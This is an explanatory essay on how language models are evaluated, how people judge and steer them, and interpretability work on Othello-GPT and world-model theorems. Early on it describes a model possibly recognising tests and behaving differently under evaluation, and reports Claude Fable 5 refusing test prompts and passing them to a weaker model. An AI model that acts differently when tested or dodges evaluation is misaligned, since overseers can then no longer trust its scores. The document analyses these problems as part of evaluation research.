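Test results also depend on the scoring rule. *CUDABeaver* (2026) asks models to repair programs for graphics processors. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 55.5% of cases when the repaired program only had to work, and in 15.5% when it also had to run at least 1.5 times as fast as a reference version. The stricter rule reduced the gap between the strongest and weakest models from about 42 percentage points to about 10, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. A ranking can therefore be reliable even when the percentages depend heavily on how success is defined.

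Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels that benchmark "Flawed," notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so an increase in scores after that date may be partly due to the upgrade. With Claude Fable 5, testers had trouble telling which model they were scoring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some test prompts and passed others to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this happened every time.

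A model may also recognize that it is taking a test. In the simplest case, it has seen the question during training and reproduces the solution, as with the leaked SWE-bench problems. It could instead recognize the style, since exam questions are tidy and self-contained and a client's emails usually aren't. A model that responded to this cue would in effect have one interpretation for exams and another for work, and no number of exam questions would reveal the second. The problem is most serious for tests of conduct, where a model may have learned that examiners reward caution. For tests of knowledge, a useful check would be to rewrite exam questions as ordinary requests and see whether the score drops.

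### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to test things they can't observe directly, such as personality. They use the term *construct validity* for how well a test score supports claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, though almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact percentages are uncertain because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately, but the overall pattern probably holds.

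Bean and colleagues also give an example of how an exam for people can be a poor test of a model even when the model has no strange misunderstanding. Contestants in the AIME, an American math competition, may not use calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with large numbers, which are harder for language models. Human exams also rarely ask the same question in several phrasings, because people usually give the same answer however it is worded. Language models sometimes don't, and the reviewers recommend testing for this.

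A benchmark can also cover less of a subject than its name suggests. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses concepts extracted from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to check what benchmark questions are about. A few heavily covered concepts dominated each benchmark's average score, so a model could do badly on the rest of the subject without the average falling much.

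Statistics can detect some of these problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two standard requirements. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest version of this analysis uses a latent factor model, which treats each score as a hidden ability multiplied by how strongly the test depends on it, plus an error specific to the test. If several math benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, one hidden ability should account for most of the correlation among their scores.

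Agreement of this kind wouldn't rule out potemkins. Four math benchmarks that all take their questions from human exams could agree almost perfectly, and a model could pass all four and still misapply the same mathematics in a company's accounts. To detect this, someone has to compare the exam scores with the model's performance on the accounts or a similar task. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 31.2% of benchmarks included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

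## Do people expect the right things of a model, and can they direct it?

People usually decide what to use a language model for after seeing a few of its answers and guessing from those what else it can do. In a 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function and set out to measure it.

### From one answer to the next

Suppose a person has seen how a model f answered a question x′. The human generalization function b(x | x′, f) is the person's estimate of the probability that the model will answer another question x correctly. The difference between this and their earlier estimate, b(x | f), shows how much seeing the answer changed their mind.

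These estimates affect how well a model performs in use, because people give it the questions they think it can answer. A benchmark reports average accuracy on a fixed mix of questions, Σ p(x)·t(x, f(x)), where p(x) is the share of question x in the mix and t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When people choose the questions, the average becomes

Σ h(x | f)·t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of question x among those people give to this particular model. One model may answer correctly everything that another can, and more, and still have the lower average in use. The paper proves that such a reversal is always possible if the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. But the user in the proof gives the better model nothing except a question it gets wrong, so only data on real people can show whether anything similar happens.

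Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of people generalizing in an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions, without learning which model it was. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

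Most randomly chosen pairs changed nobody's mind. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages and, after each one, trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, then asked mostly about those. On a final set of 492 pairs, BERT ranked a pair that changed beliefs above one that didn't 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People's generalizations are therefore regular enough to predict. (GPT-4, given ten examples in its prompt, managed only 64%.)

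### When the better model does worse

A more accurate model can cost its user more. In an invented example, a shop gets 60 routine emails and 40 refund requests a week. A mistake costs $1 on a routine email and $50 on a refund, while handling a refund by hand costs $5 in staff time. The owner tries each model on one refund and, if it gets that one right, hands over all the refunds.

| Invented example | Small model | Large model |
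|---|---|---|
| Routine emails it gets right | 54 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Refunds it gets right | 4 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Accuracy on all 100 tasks | 58% | 85% |
| Result of the owner's trial | wrong | right |
| What the owner hands over | routine emails only | everything |
| Cost of the model's mistakes | $6 | $603 |
| Cost of refunds done by hand | $200 | $0 |
| Total cost | $206 | $603 |

Letting the model handle a refund saves $5 if the model is right and loses an extra $45 if it is wrong, so it saves money on average only if the model is right more than 90% of the time. The large model is right 70% of the time, so an owner who knew that would give it only the routine emails and pay $203, slightly less than with the small model.

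To score real models, Vafa and colleagues use a weight α for how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. In the shop, α is 45/5 = 9. If y is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and b is the person's belief that it will be right, the score for one question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

A model gets credit when people believe an answer that is right, and α times as much when they disbelieve one that is wrong. The researchers average this credit over pairs of questions and divide by the highest total possible. Each α corresponds to a threshold α/(1 + α), the confidence a user would need before relying on the model. The table shows four of the eight models they scored.

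| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 is the best of the eight at 50% and 90%, and the worst at 99%, which the paper puts down to inflated expectations.

The reversal is much weaker evidence than the invented shop example might suggest. At 99%, the eight scores lie within 0.013 of each other, and the table gives no standard errors. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates of what people would think for 500 sampled pairs.

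The score at high thresholds also hardly depends on how many mistakes a model makes. With α at 99, nearly all of the score comes from the questions the model got wrong, and dividing by the highest possible total cancels out how many there were. GPT-4's 0.379 means roughly that people would have given it a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. So people anticipated GPT-4's mistakes slightly less well, but this doesn't show that relying on GPT-4 would have done more damage overall. Someone who required 99% confidence wouldn't rely on either model if they gave it about a 60% chance of being right.

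### Expecting human strengths and weaknesses

In one example from the survey, Llama-2 70B worked out who was playing where after some soccer players traded positions. Respondents became more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it failed. The same inference would have been reasonable about a person. In a small side study with chemistry and logic questions, people's confidence matched the accuracy of other people better than that of language models, although they didn't know whether they were judging a person or a model.

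Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute such mistakes to projection, the assumption that whatever is hard for humans is hard for an AI. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 and a group of people 414 school math problems. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%, but a problem's difficulty for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it. Other participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems people find hard, though difficulty affected these predictions only half as much as it affected their predictions of a person's answers. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

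*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf were closer to what humans chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

But projection doesn't always change what people do. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people a tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for a chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as errors increased, but whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant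 difference.

The two results may be compatible. The participants who judged ChatGPT's math saw only one answer before they updated their beliefs, so the difficulty of the problem was one of the few clues they had. The participants in the diagram study saw ten attempts and a summary with the error rate. The diagrams also had only three to seven boxes, and that range may have been too narrow for a failure on an easy diagram to seem alarming.

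### Does experience correct expectations?

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, describes users who gradually learn from experience how far to trust a model. Experiments suggest that this learning is slow and depends on finding out when the model was wrong.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant, with a fixed accuracy for each task, for grammar correction, travel planning and questions about images. People revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence). They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When their estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate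 for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat forming a fresh estimate for each task as the rational benchmark. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task is often somewhat better at others, and carrying beliefs over is a mistake only if people do so more than the real correlation between tasks justifies.

Even after many rounds of feedback, people may not learn which problems a model handles better than a person. Dreyfuss and Raux sorted their problems into an easy set, where people did better than the AI (78% against 66%), and a hard set, where the AI did much better (66% against 23%). Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and each time learned whether their choice had succeeded. Afterwards, 34% still gave both sets to the AI. This may be partly because participants saw only the result of the option they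 chose, so someone who always picked the AI never learned that people were better at the easy problems.

The most worrying results come from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In their first experiment, 123 students each discussed five questions with GPT-4.5. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had instructions to argue for one of them, whether or not it was true. For the first four questions, the model argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The students were unsure about the fifth question, and the model always disagreed with them. They switched to its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right earlier, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong.

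When a question has two possible answers, an adviser who is reliably wrong is as useful as one who is reliably right, since one can choose the other answer. The students had noticed the bad record and rated that adviser 5.6 out of 7 for how often it was wrong, but they were still more likely than not to follow its advice.

Without feedback, an adviser's record no longer helped people decide whether to follow its advice. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. People without feedback followed the right adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. These exact rates probably don't carry over to ordinary assistants, which aren't instructed to defend falsehoods. But people who ask for financial or dietary advice also learn late, if ever, whether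 it was good.

It is hard to know how much of this applies to people who have used much better models for years. Vafa and colleagues expected the human generalization function to change as people became familiar with language models, and recommended measuring it repeatedly, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the survey with current models. The newer studies don't answer the question either, because GPT-4.5 has since been retired and the grammar and diagram experiments controlled which errors people saw.

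As models improve, overconfidence in them does less harm per question but becomes harder to correct. If a model gets one answer in a hundred wrong, someone who checks ten answers has about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. That person correctly learns that the model is good, but learns nothing about where it fails.

### Getting the output one has in mind

Someone who knows exactly what a model is capable of may still not know how to ask for it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these problems. Let r measure how well an output satisfies a user, let X be all possible outputs, and let S be the outputs the model can produce. If r\*(X) and r\*(S) are the best values of r within each set, and the user ends up with the output h, then

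r\*(X) − r(h) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h)].

The first bracket is the producibility gap, the part of the shortfall due to what the model can't make. The second is the steerability gap, the part due to the user's failure to get the best thing the model can make. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best imaginable picture is worth 10 to a user, the best the model could draw is worth 9, and the one the user gets is worth 5. The producibility gap is then 1 and the steerability gap is 4.

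Researchers usually can't measure the second gap, because they don't know what a user wants or whether the model could have produced it. Vafa and colleagues solve both problems by asking people to prompt a model to reproduce a picture it has already made. The researchers then know what the user wants and that the model can produce it.

They tested ten image models with 277 people and 554 goal images, and allowed five attempts at each. Other people then judged the results.

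- Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and would have been "very satisfied" with only 10%.
- The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.
- In 54% of cases, the user's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model had made from it. By the fifth attempt, this had risen to 62%.

The last result suggests that bad descriptions are only part of the problem. If a model follows a prompt well, the prompt should nearly always fit the resulting picture best.

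The researchers also checked how much users were learning by having a language model rewrite each user's first prompt without seeing either picture. The best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement of the user's best attempt when the model had the same number of tries, and 87% when it had twenty. Users got immediate feedback, unlike many people who ask for advice, but a wrong picture doesn't show which words would have produced the right one.

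Some of the gap also comes from chance. Image models start from random noise, set by a number called a seed, so the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds. Users didn't know the goal image's seed, and letting them choose seeds made no significant difference. Rerunning the original prompt with new seeds would give a baseline for how close users could get even with a perfect description.

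The results for text are less convincing. Users had to get one of five language models to rewrite a news headline so that it matched a target, without using any of the target's new words. Raters were very satisfied with fewer than a fifth of the results, and the last attempt beat the first only about half the time. But the ban made users hint at words they could have typed outside the experiment. One user who wanted "Sopranos" asked for a headline that would "highlight the high-pitched voice of the artist."

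### A different way to steer

Vafa and colleagues then tried to make an image model easier to direct. The user writes one prompt, and in each later round the model offers two variations of the current picture. The user picks one or keeps the current picture. A second version uses reinforcement learning to set how different the variations should be in each round. It is trained with simulated users who always pick the picture closest to the goal.

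The researchers compared these methods with ordinary prompting in a study of 500 people, using everyday images and abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe. The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the goal than the first, and the average gain on DreamSim, an automatic measure of how similar two images look.

| Method | Everyday images: improved | Average gain | Tile patterns: improved | Average gain |
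|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| Choosing variations | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
| Choosing variations, with reinforcement learning | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

The average gain more than doubled for both kinds of image. Part of this increase may come from the rules of the comparison, because people who choose variations can always keep a good picture, while prompt writers are judged on their fifth attempt even if their third was better. Letting prompt writers submit their best attempt would be fairer. Reinforcement learning's contribution is also uncertain, because its advantage over random variations on everyday images is less than two standard errors. The test used only one small model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it shows that a designer can reduce the steerability gap without giving the model new abilities.

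### Who should adapt?

Vafa and colleagues propose in the 2024 paper that the best language model is the one for which people can most reliably judge where it will succeed. Used alone, this standard could rank a worse model higher, because a model that gets everything wrong is easy to predict. Steerability has the same problem, since a model that can draw only one picture is perfectly steerable. When the researchers restricted an image model to a few seeds, it became easier to steer but less able to match other images. Both measures should therefore be read alongside a measure of ability.

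A model can also be predictable without failing where people fail. Anthis and colleagues give the example of calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, yet nobody misjudges them. They treat whether a tool's strengths match users' expectations as a separate question from whether users can clearly see those strengths. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if its reliability is uneven and users can't tell where it is weak. Removing a model's unexpected strengths just to make it resemble a person would be wasteful, since making its weaknesses visible would also help.

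According to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), models' internal confidence matched their accuracy much better than did the confidence of people who had read the models' explanations. If that holds for newer models, showing users a model's internal confidence could correct some of their expectations before they have to learn from a mistake.

How an AI is presented also affects how people delegate to it. In the experiment with 60 decisions, Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name and a typewriter effect for one group, and described it to the other as a black box. In the black-box group, 15% gave the AI all the work, compared with 34% in the other group, and 73% divided the work correctly, compared with 55%. These numbers are rough because each group had fewer than 60 people, but the change is easy to make.

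Users can reasonably adapt more when they find out quickly whether an answer was right, as a programmer does by running the code. When they find out months later or never, the experiments give little reason to expect them to learn from practice, so the designer has to supply the missing information another way.

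## What goes on inside a model that predicts well

Users and testers mostly see a model's answers, and very different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Someone with access to the network can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change them to see how the answer is affected. Researchers who do this work, called mechanistic interpretability, have found good evidence that some networks compute the state of the world they are predicting, and that they do it in ways few programmers would have chosen.

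### Equal scores, different mechanisms

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that researchers trained to recognize malignant skin lesions. It did well on photographs like those in its training data, but it had learned to associate rulers with malignancy because the training photographs of malignant lesions were more likely to include one. A network that relied on rulers could score as well on such photographs as one that relied on the appearance of the lesions, but it could misclassify a harmless mole photographed next to a ruler.

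*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. If every answer is yes or no, the number of functions that agree on a whole test doubles with each input the test leaves out. Leaving out 20 inputs allows 2²⁰ functions, or more than a million. Training picks one of them, and the choice can depend on things nobody decided, such as the random starting weights. Breiman's Rashomon effect is the same problem for a statistician who wants an explanation, since equally accurate models can differ on which variables matter.

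If two models agree on every input that a task can present, they get the same score on that task however many questions the tester asks. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the task, as Vafa and colleagues did with detours, or look inside the models.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked inside a transformer called Othello-GPT. They trained it on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, using a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disk. They never gave it the board, the rules, or any indication of which squares are neighbors. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began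 with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then used representation probes to check whether the network computes the board:

1. Run the network on partial games and record the 512 numbers (activations) that one of its layers outputs after the latest move.
2. Work out the true board from the moves with an ordinary program.
3. Train a small predictor to tell from the 512 numbers whether a given square is empty, black or white.
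4. Test the predictor on activations that weren't in its training data.
5. Do the same with an untrained network for comparison.

The simplest predictor is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each of the three answers and chooses the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear predictor has a layer of its own between the numbers and the answers, so it can detect more complicated combinations of the numbers. The table shows the share of squares each type got wrong, at whichever layer of the network gave the best result.

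| Type of representation probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board, is strong evidence that the network had computed the board only if the predictor is too simple to do the computation itself. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* explains that a predictor of limited capacity is accurate only to the extent that its input is informative. Mitchell recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the nonlinear results did not impress her, because the activations might be merely a compressed list of the moves, from which a powerful enough predictor could work out the board.

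The comparison with the untrained network partly answers her objection. That network's activations also depend on the moves, yet the same kind of nonlinear predictor got a quarter of the squares wrong. Still, training could have put the moves into a form the predictor could use more easily, without producing a representation of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a better answer by training linear probes to classify each square as empty, "mine" or "yours," relative to the player whose turn it is. The probes were up to 99.6% accurate, or about one wrong square in every four boards. The new labels suit the task because the legal moves depend on whose disks the next player can capture, not on the disks' colors. Working out from "mine" whether a disk is black requires combining that label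 with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. This result changed Mitchell's mind about the evidence, and she reports that she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

The episode also shows that a failed probe is only weak evidence that a network lacks a representation. The activations encoded the board in a simple form all along, but the first linear probes used the wrong labels. The dispute over the orbit experiments raised a similar possibility, that a network represents a planet's state in Kepler's terms while the tester looks for Newton's.

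### Changing the board

A probe could read the board perfectly from the network's activations even if the network didn't use that information to choose moves. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a board with one disk changed, then let the network finish its computation. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting both the legal moves left out and the illegal ones included.

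The network averaged 0.12 such errors, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. On boards that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the network can't have learned from any training game which moves to make on those boards. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit, adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. They could also erase a disk by adding the direction for "empty," after which the network averaged 0.02 errors.

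These experiments show that researchers can decode the board from the network and that the network uses it to predict legal moves, but not that it uses the board for every task or even every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onward, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the whole board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the full board. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

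New tasks are a harder test of the third claim. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks on new labels, the way the networks generalized depended only weakly on the state of the board. The taxi network could make an illegal turn even when its activations encoded the correct intersection.

### Many small rules

None of this explains how Othello-GPT works out the board. A person would start with the opening position and update it after each move. A transformer can't do this, since it has no loop, and as Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as the longest game has moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

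In 2024, students in a training program run by Nanda looked for the mechanism and, according to Mitchell, found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One artificial neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already disks on B4 and C4. It pushes the network toward marking B4, C4 and D4 as that player's disks. This is often right, because a move to A4 captures the disks on B4 and C4 if they are the opponent's and D4 is the player's own. But the neuron responds regardless of whose disks they are, so it is sometimes wrong, and other rules have to outweigh it. The students conjectured that the network computes the whole board by adding up such rules, although they had not ruled out a more compact method.

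Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar in ordinary language models. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts like "226 − 68 =". They swapped in activations from a different problem, one part of the model at a time, and measured how much the answer changed. The parts that mattered reproduced 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

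Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one is active in subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more probable. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of pattern.

Rules this coarse can still produce an exact answer when combined. Suppose one rule favors answers from 150 to 179, another favors numbers ending in 8, and a third favors numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158, the correct answer, fits the third.

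To show that the model depends on its rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type. On the problems that type applied to, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It didn't fall to zero, partly because several other rules apply to each problem. When they switched off neurons from all the types relevant to a problem, accuracy dropped much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from irrelevant types. When the model got a problem wrong, it was generally because the applicable rules didn't push strongly enough toward the right answer, not because there were too few of them.

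The researchers caution that they defined the types of rule themselves, so they may have found the patterns that people recognize easily. The models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and a model that receives separate digits might learn something closer to the method taught in school. The models also answered immediately, whereas current reasoning models can write out intermediate steps.

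### Can a collection of rules be a world model?

The agenda's definition concerns only behavior, so a thousand local rules that together give the right answer in every state meet it as well as one elegant rule does. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games nearly passed both the compression and the distinction tests, even though it seems to compute the board from a collection of rules.

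Mitchell also wants a world model to be abstract, so that it carries over to new situations, and to make answers easy to obtain. A rule about A4, B4 and C4 doesn't help with the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and the whole collection of rules would be of little use on a ten-by-ten board. She compares the collection to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles.

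Whether this matters depends on the domain. Othello has a fixed board, so enough local rules can cover every case, and a designer who only needs legal moves has no reason to object to them. Arithmetic is different because there are infinitely many whole numbers. Nikankin and colleagues also say that heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, but that probably no arithmetic heuristic generalizes to all possible results.

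### What a competent agent must contain

Four researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to prove that competence requires a world model, whatever the network looks like inside. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

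- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state.
- The agent accepts goals made of up to n subgoals in order, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher," as well as goals that it can satisfy in either of two ways. It doesn't choose its actions at random.
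- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If these hold, a tester can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals with 10 subgoals, 0.075 for 100 and 0.0075 for 10,000. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain a more accurate model.

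The proof works by making the agent choose between bets. Suppose that a robot sometimes fails to open a sticky door, and a tester wants to know how often it succeeds. The tester gives it a goal it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- press the left button, then try the door ten times and open it at most r times;
- press the right button, then try the door ten times and open it more than r times.

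The tester repeats this for each r from 0 to 10. If the robot succeeds 70% of the time, "more than r" is the better bet up to r = 6, and "at most r" is better from r = 7. A robot that always takes the better bet will switch buttons at 7, which shows the tester that its success rate is between about 65% and 74%. More attempts would narrow the range. The tester can learn the whole model by doing the same for every state, action and outcome. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, which is why δ appears in the formula.

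The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next action and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

The proof uses unusual goals, such as "Open the door at most seven times out of ten." This is almost a question about the probability that the door opens, so it isn't surprising that an agent that handles all such goals well has information about those probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes this clearer by extending the theorem to agents that can't see the full state. In that setting, an agent can do as well as possible by choosing the better bet and then acting at random, so it doesn't need to be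 able to find its way around. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The extension also covers agents that choose at random, but only if δ is below one half, because an agent that picks between the two bets by flipping a coin is always at least half as good as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

### Why the theorem doesn't contradict the failures

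The taxi models, which planned routes well but had faulty maps, don't contradict the theorem because they don't meet its assumptions. The theorem requires good performance on every goal in its class. The taxi models accept only one kind of goal, a single destination, and their 99% success rate is an average over ordinary trips. The models trained on shortest paths stopped finding valid routes after a few detours.

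The theorem is especially strict for a street grid. Assuming an illegal turn leaves the taxi where it is, every turn either works or doesn't, so P is always 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. Any agent that met the theorem's assumptions there, even for goals with only two subgoals, would have to contain an exact street map. So evidence that a model's behavior doesn't fit any exact map is also evidence that it would fail at some of these goals.

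When outcomes depend partly on chance, the theorem leaves more room for error about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound on the error for n = 100 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability itself. An agent can stay within that bound and still be badly wrong about how often rare events happen, which matters if the rare event is an accident.

The assumptions may also be stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents on random actions in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the world was tiny and the training data covered it through random exploration, which also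 produced the taxi model's best map.

Other researchers have taken the theorem to establish more than this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model that simulates environments for agents, cites it as showing that general-purpose agents need world models. That is correct if "general" means meeting the theorem's conditions, but nobody seems to have shown that a language-model agent meets them. Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem proves only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

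### Two readings of the evidence

People who think language models have genuine world models usually argue that training to predict text pushes a model to learn one. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network trained to predict it learns a compressed, usable representation of the world behind it. Othello-GPT is a small working example, since the moves it learned to predict are a projection of a board it never received. According to Mitchell, the first Othello paper impressed Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain.

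*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that findings about models' internal computations make it hard to maintain that language models are little more than huge tables of answers. It compares that idea to "Blockhead," the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that seems intelligent because it has memorized a reply to everything. The 2026 studies of the taxi and orbit networks partly support this argument, because both found more usable structure in the activations than the networks' outputs suggested.

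Mitchell accepts that there is some evidence of world models in networks trained on narrow domains such as Othello, chess and mazes, but doesn't think there is yet strong evidence of abstract world models in large language models. The Othello results don't easily extend to language, partly because people write a great deal about some situations and almost nothing about others. In that respect, text is more like championship games than random play. The network trained on championship games got 5.17% of its moves wrong and encoded the board much less accurately than the one trained on random play.

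Mitchell also suggests why people might form more abstract models than networks do. People have to find general rules because they have little working memory and can't learn millions of special ones. A large network can store an enormous number of special rules, so it needs general ones less. She thinks developers may have to put constraints like people's on their models to make them generalize better.

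## Ways to give a model a better world model

Researchers have tried several versions of the constraints Mitchell has in mind. They have limited how far back a network can look, built laws of physics into its structure, and trained it to predict more than the next token. They have also used more varied training data, and some propose having a separate simulator track the state.

A remedy is most useful if it doesn't require its designer to know the true world in advance, since anyone who has the street map can use the map directly. It should also work on large models, and it should improve a model's performance on new tasks as well as its test score. No remedy has yet clearly met all three conditions.

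### What a transformer can represent

A transformer can track the state of a world over a hundred moves without needing a layer for each move. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* for automata that read a sequence of tokens and output the state after each one. So if a transformer fails to recover a world of this kind, the cause isn't necessarily that it has too few layers to represent it.

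The construction treats each token as a function from states to states. Suppose a frog sits on one of three lily pads and moves left or right if it can. "Left" sends pads 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 1 and 2, and "right" sends them to 2, 3 and 3. "Left, then right" therefore sends them to 2, 2 and 3, so the two moves can be combined without knowing where the frog started. One layer can combine neighboring moves into pairs, the next can combine pairs into fours, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 moves, because 2⁷ is 128.

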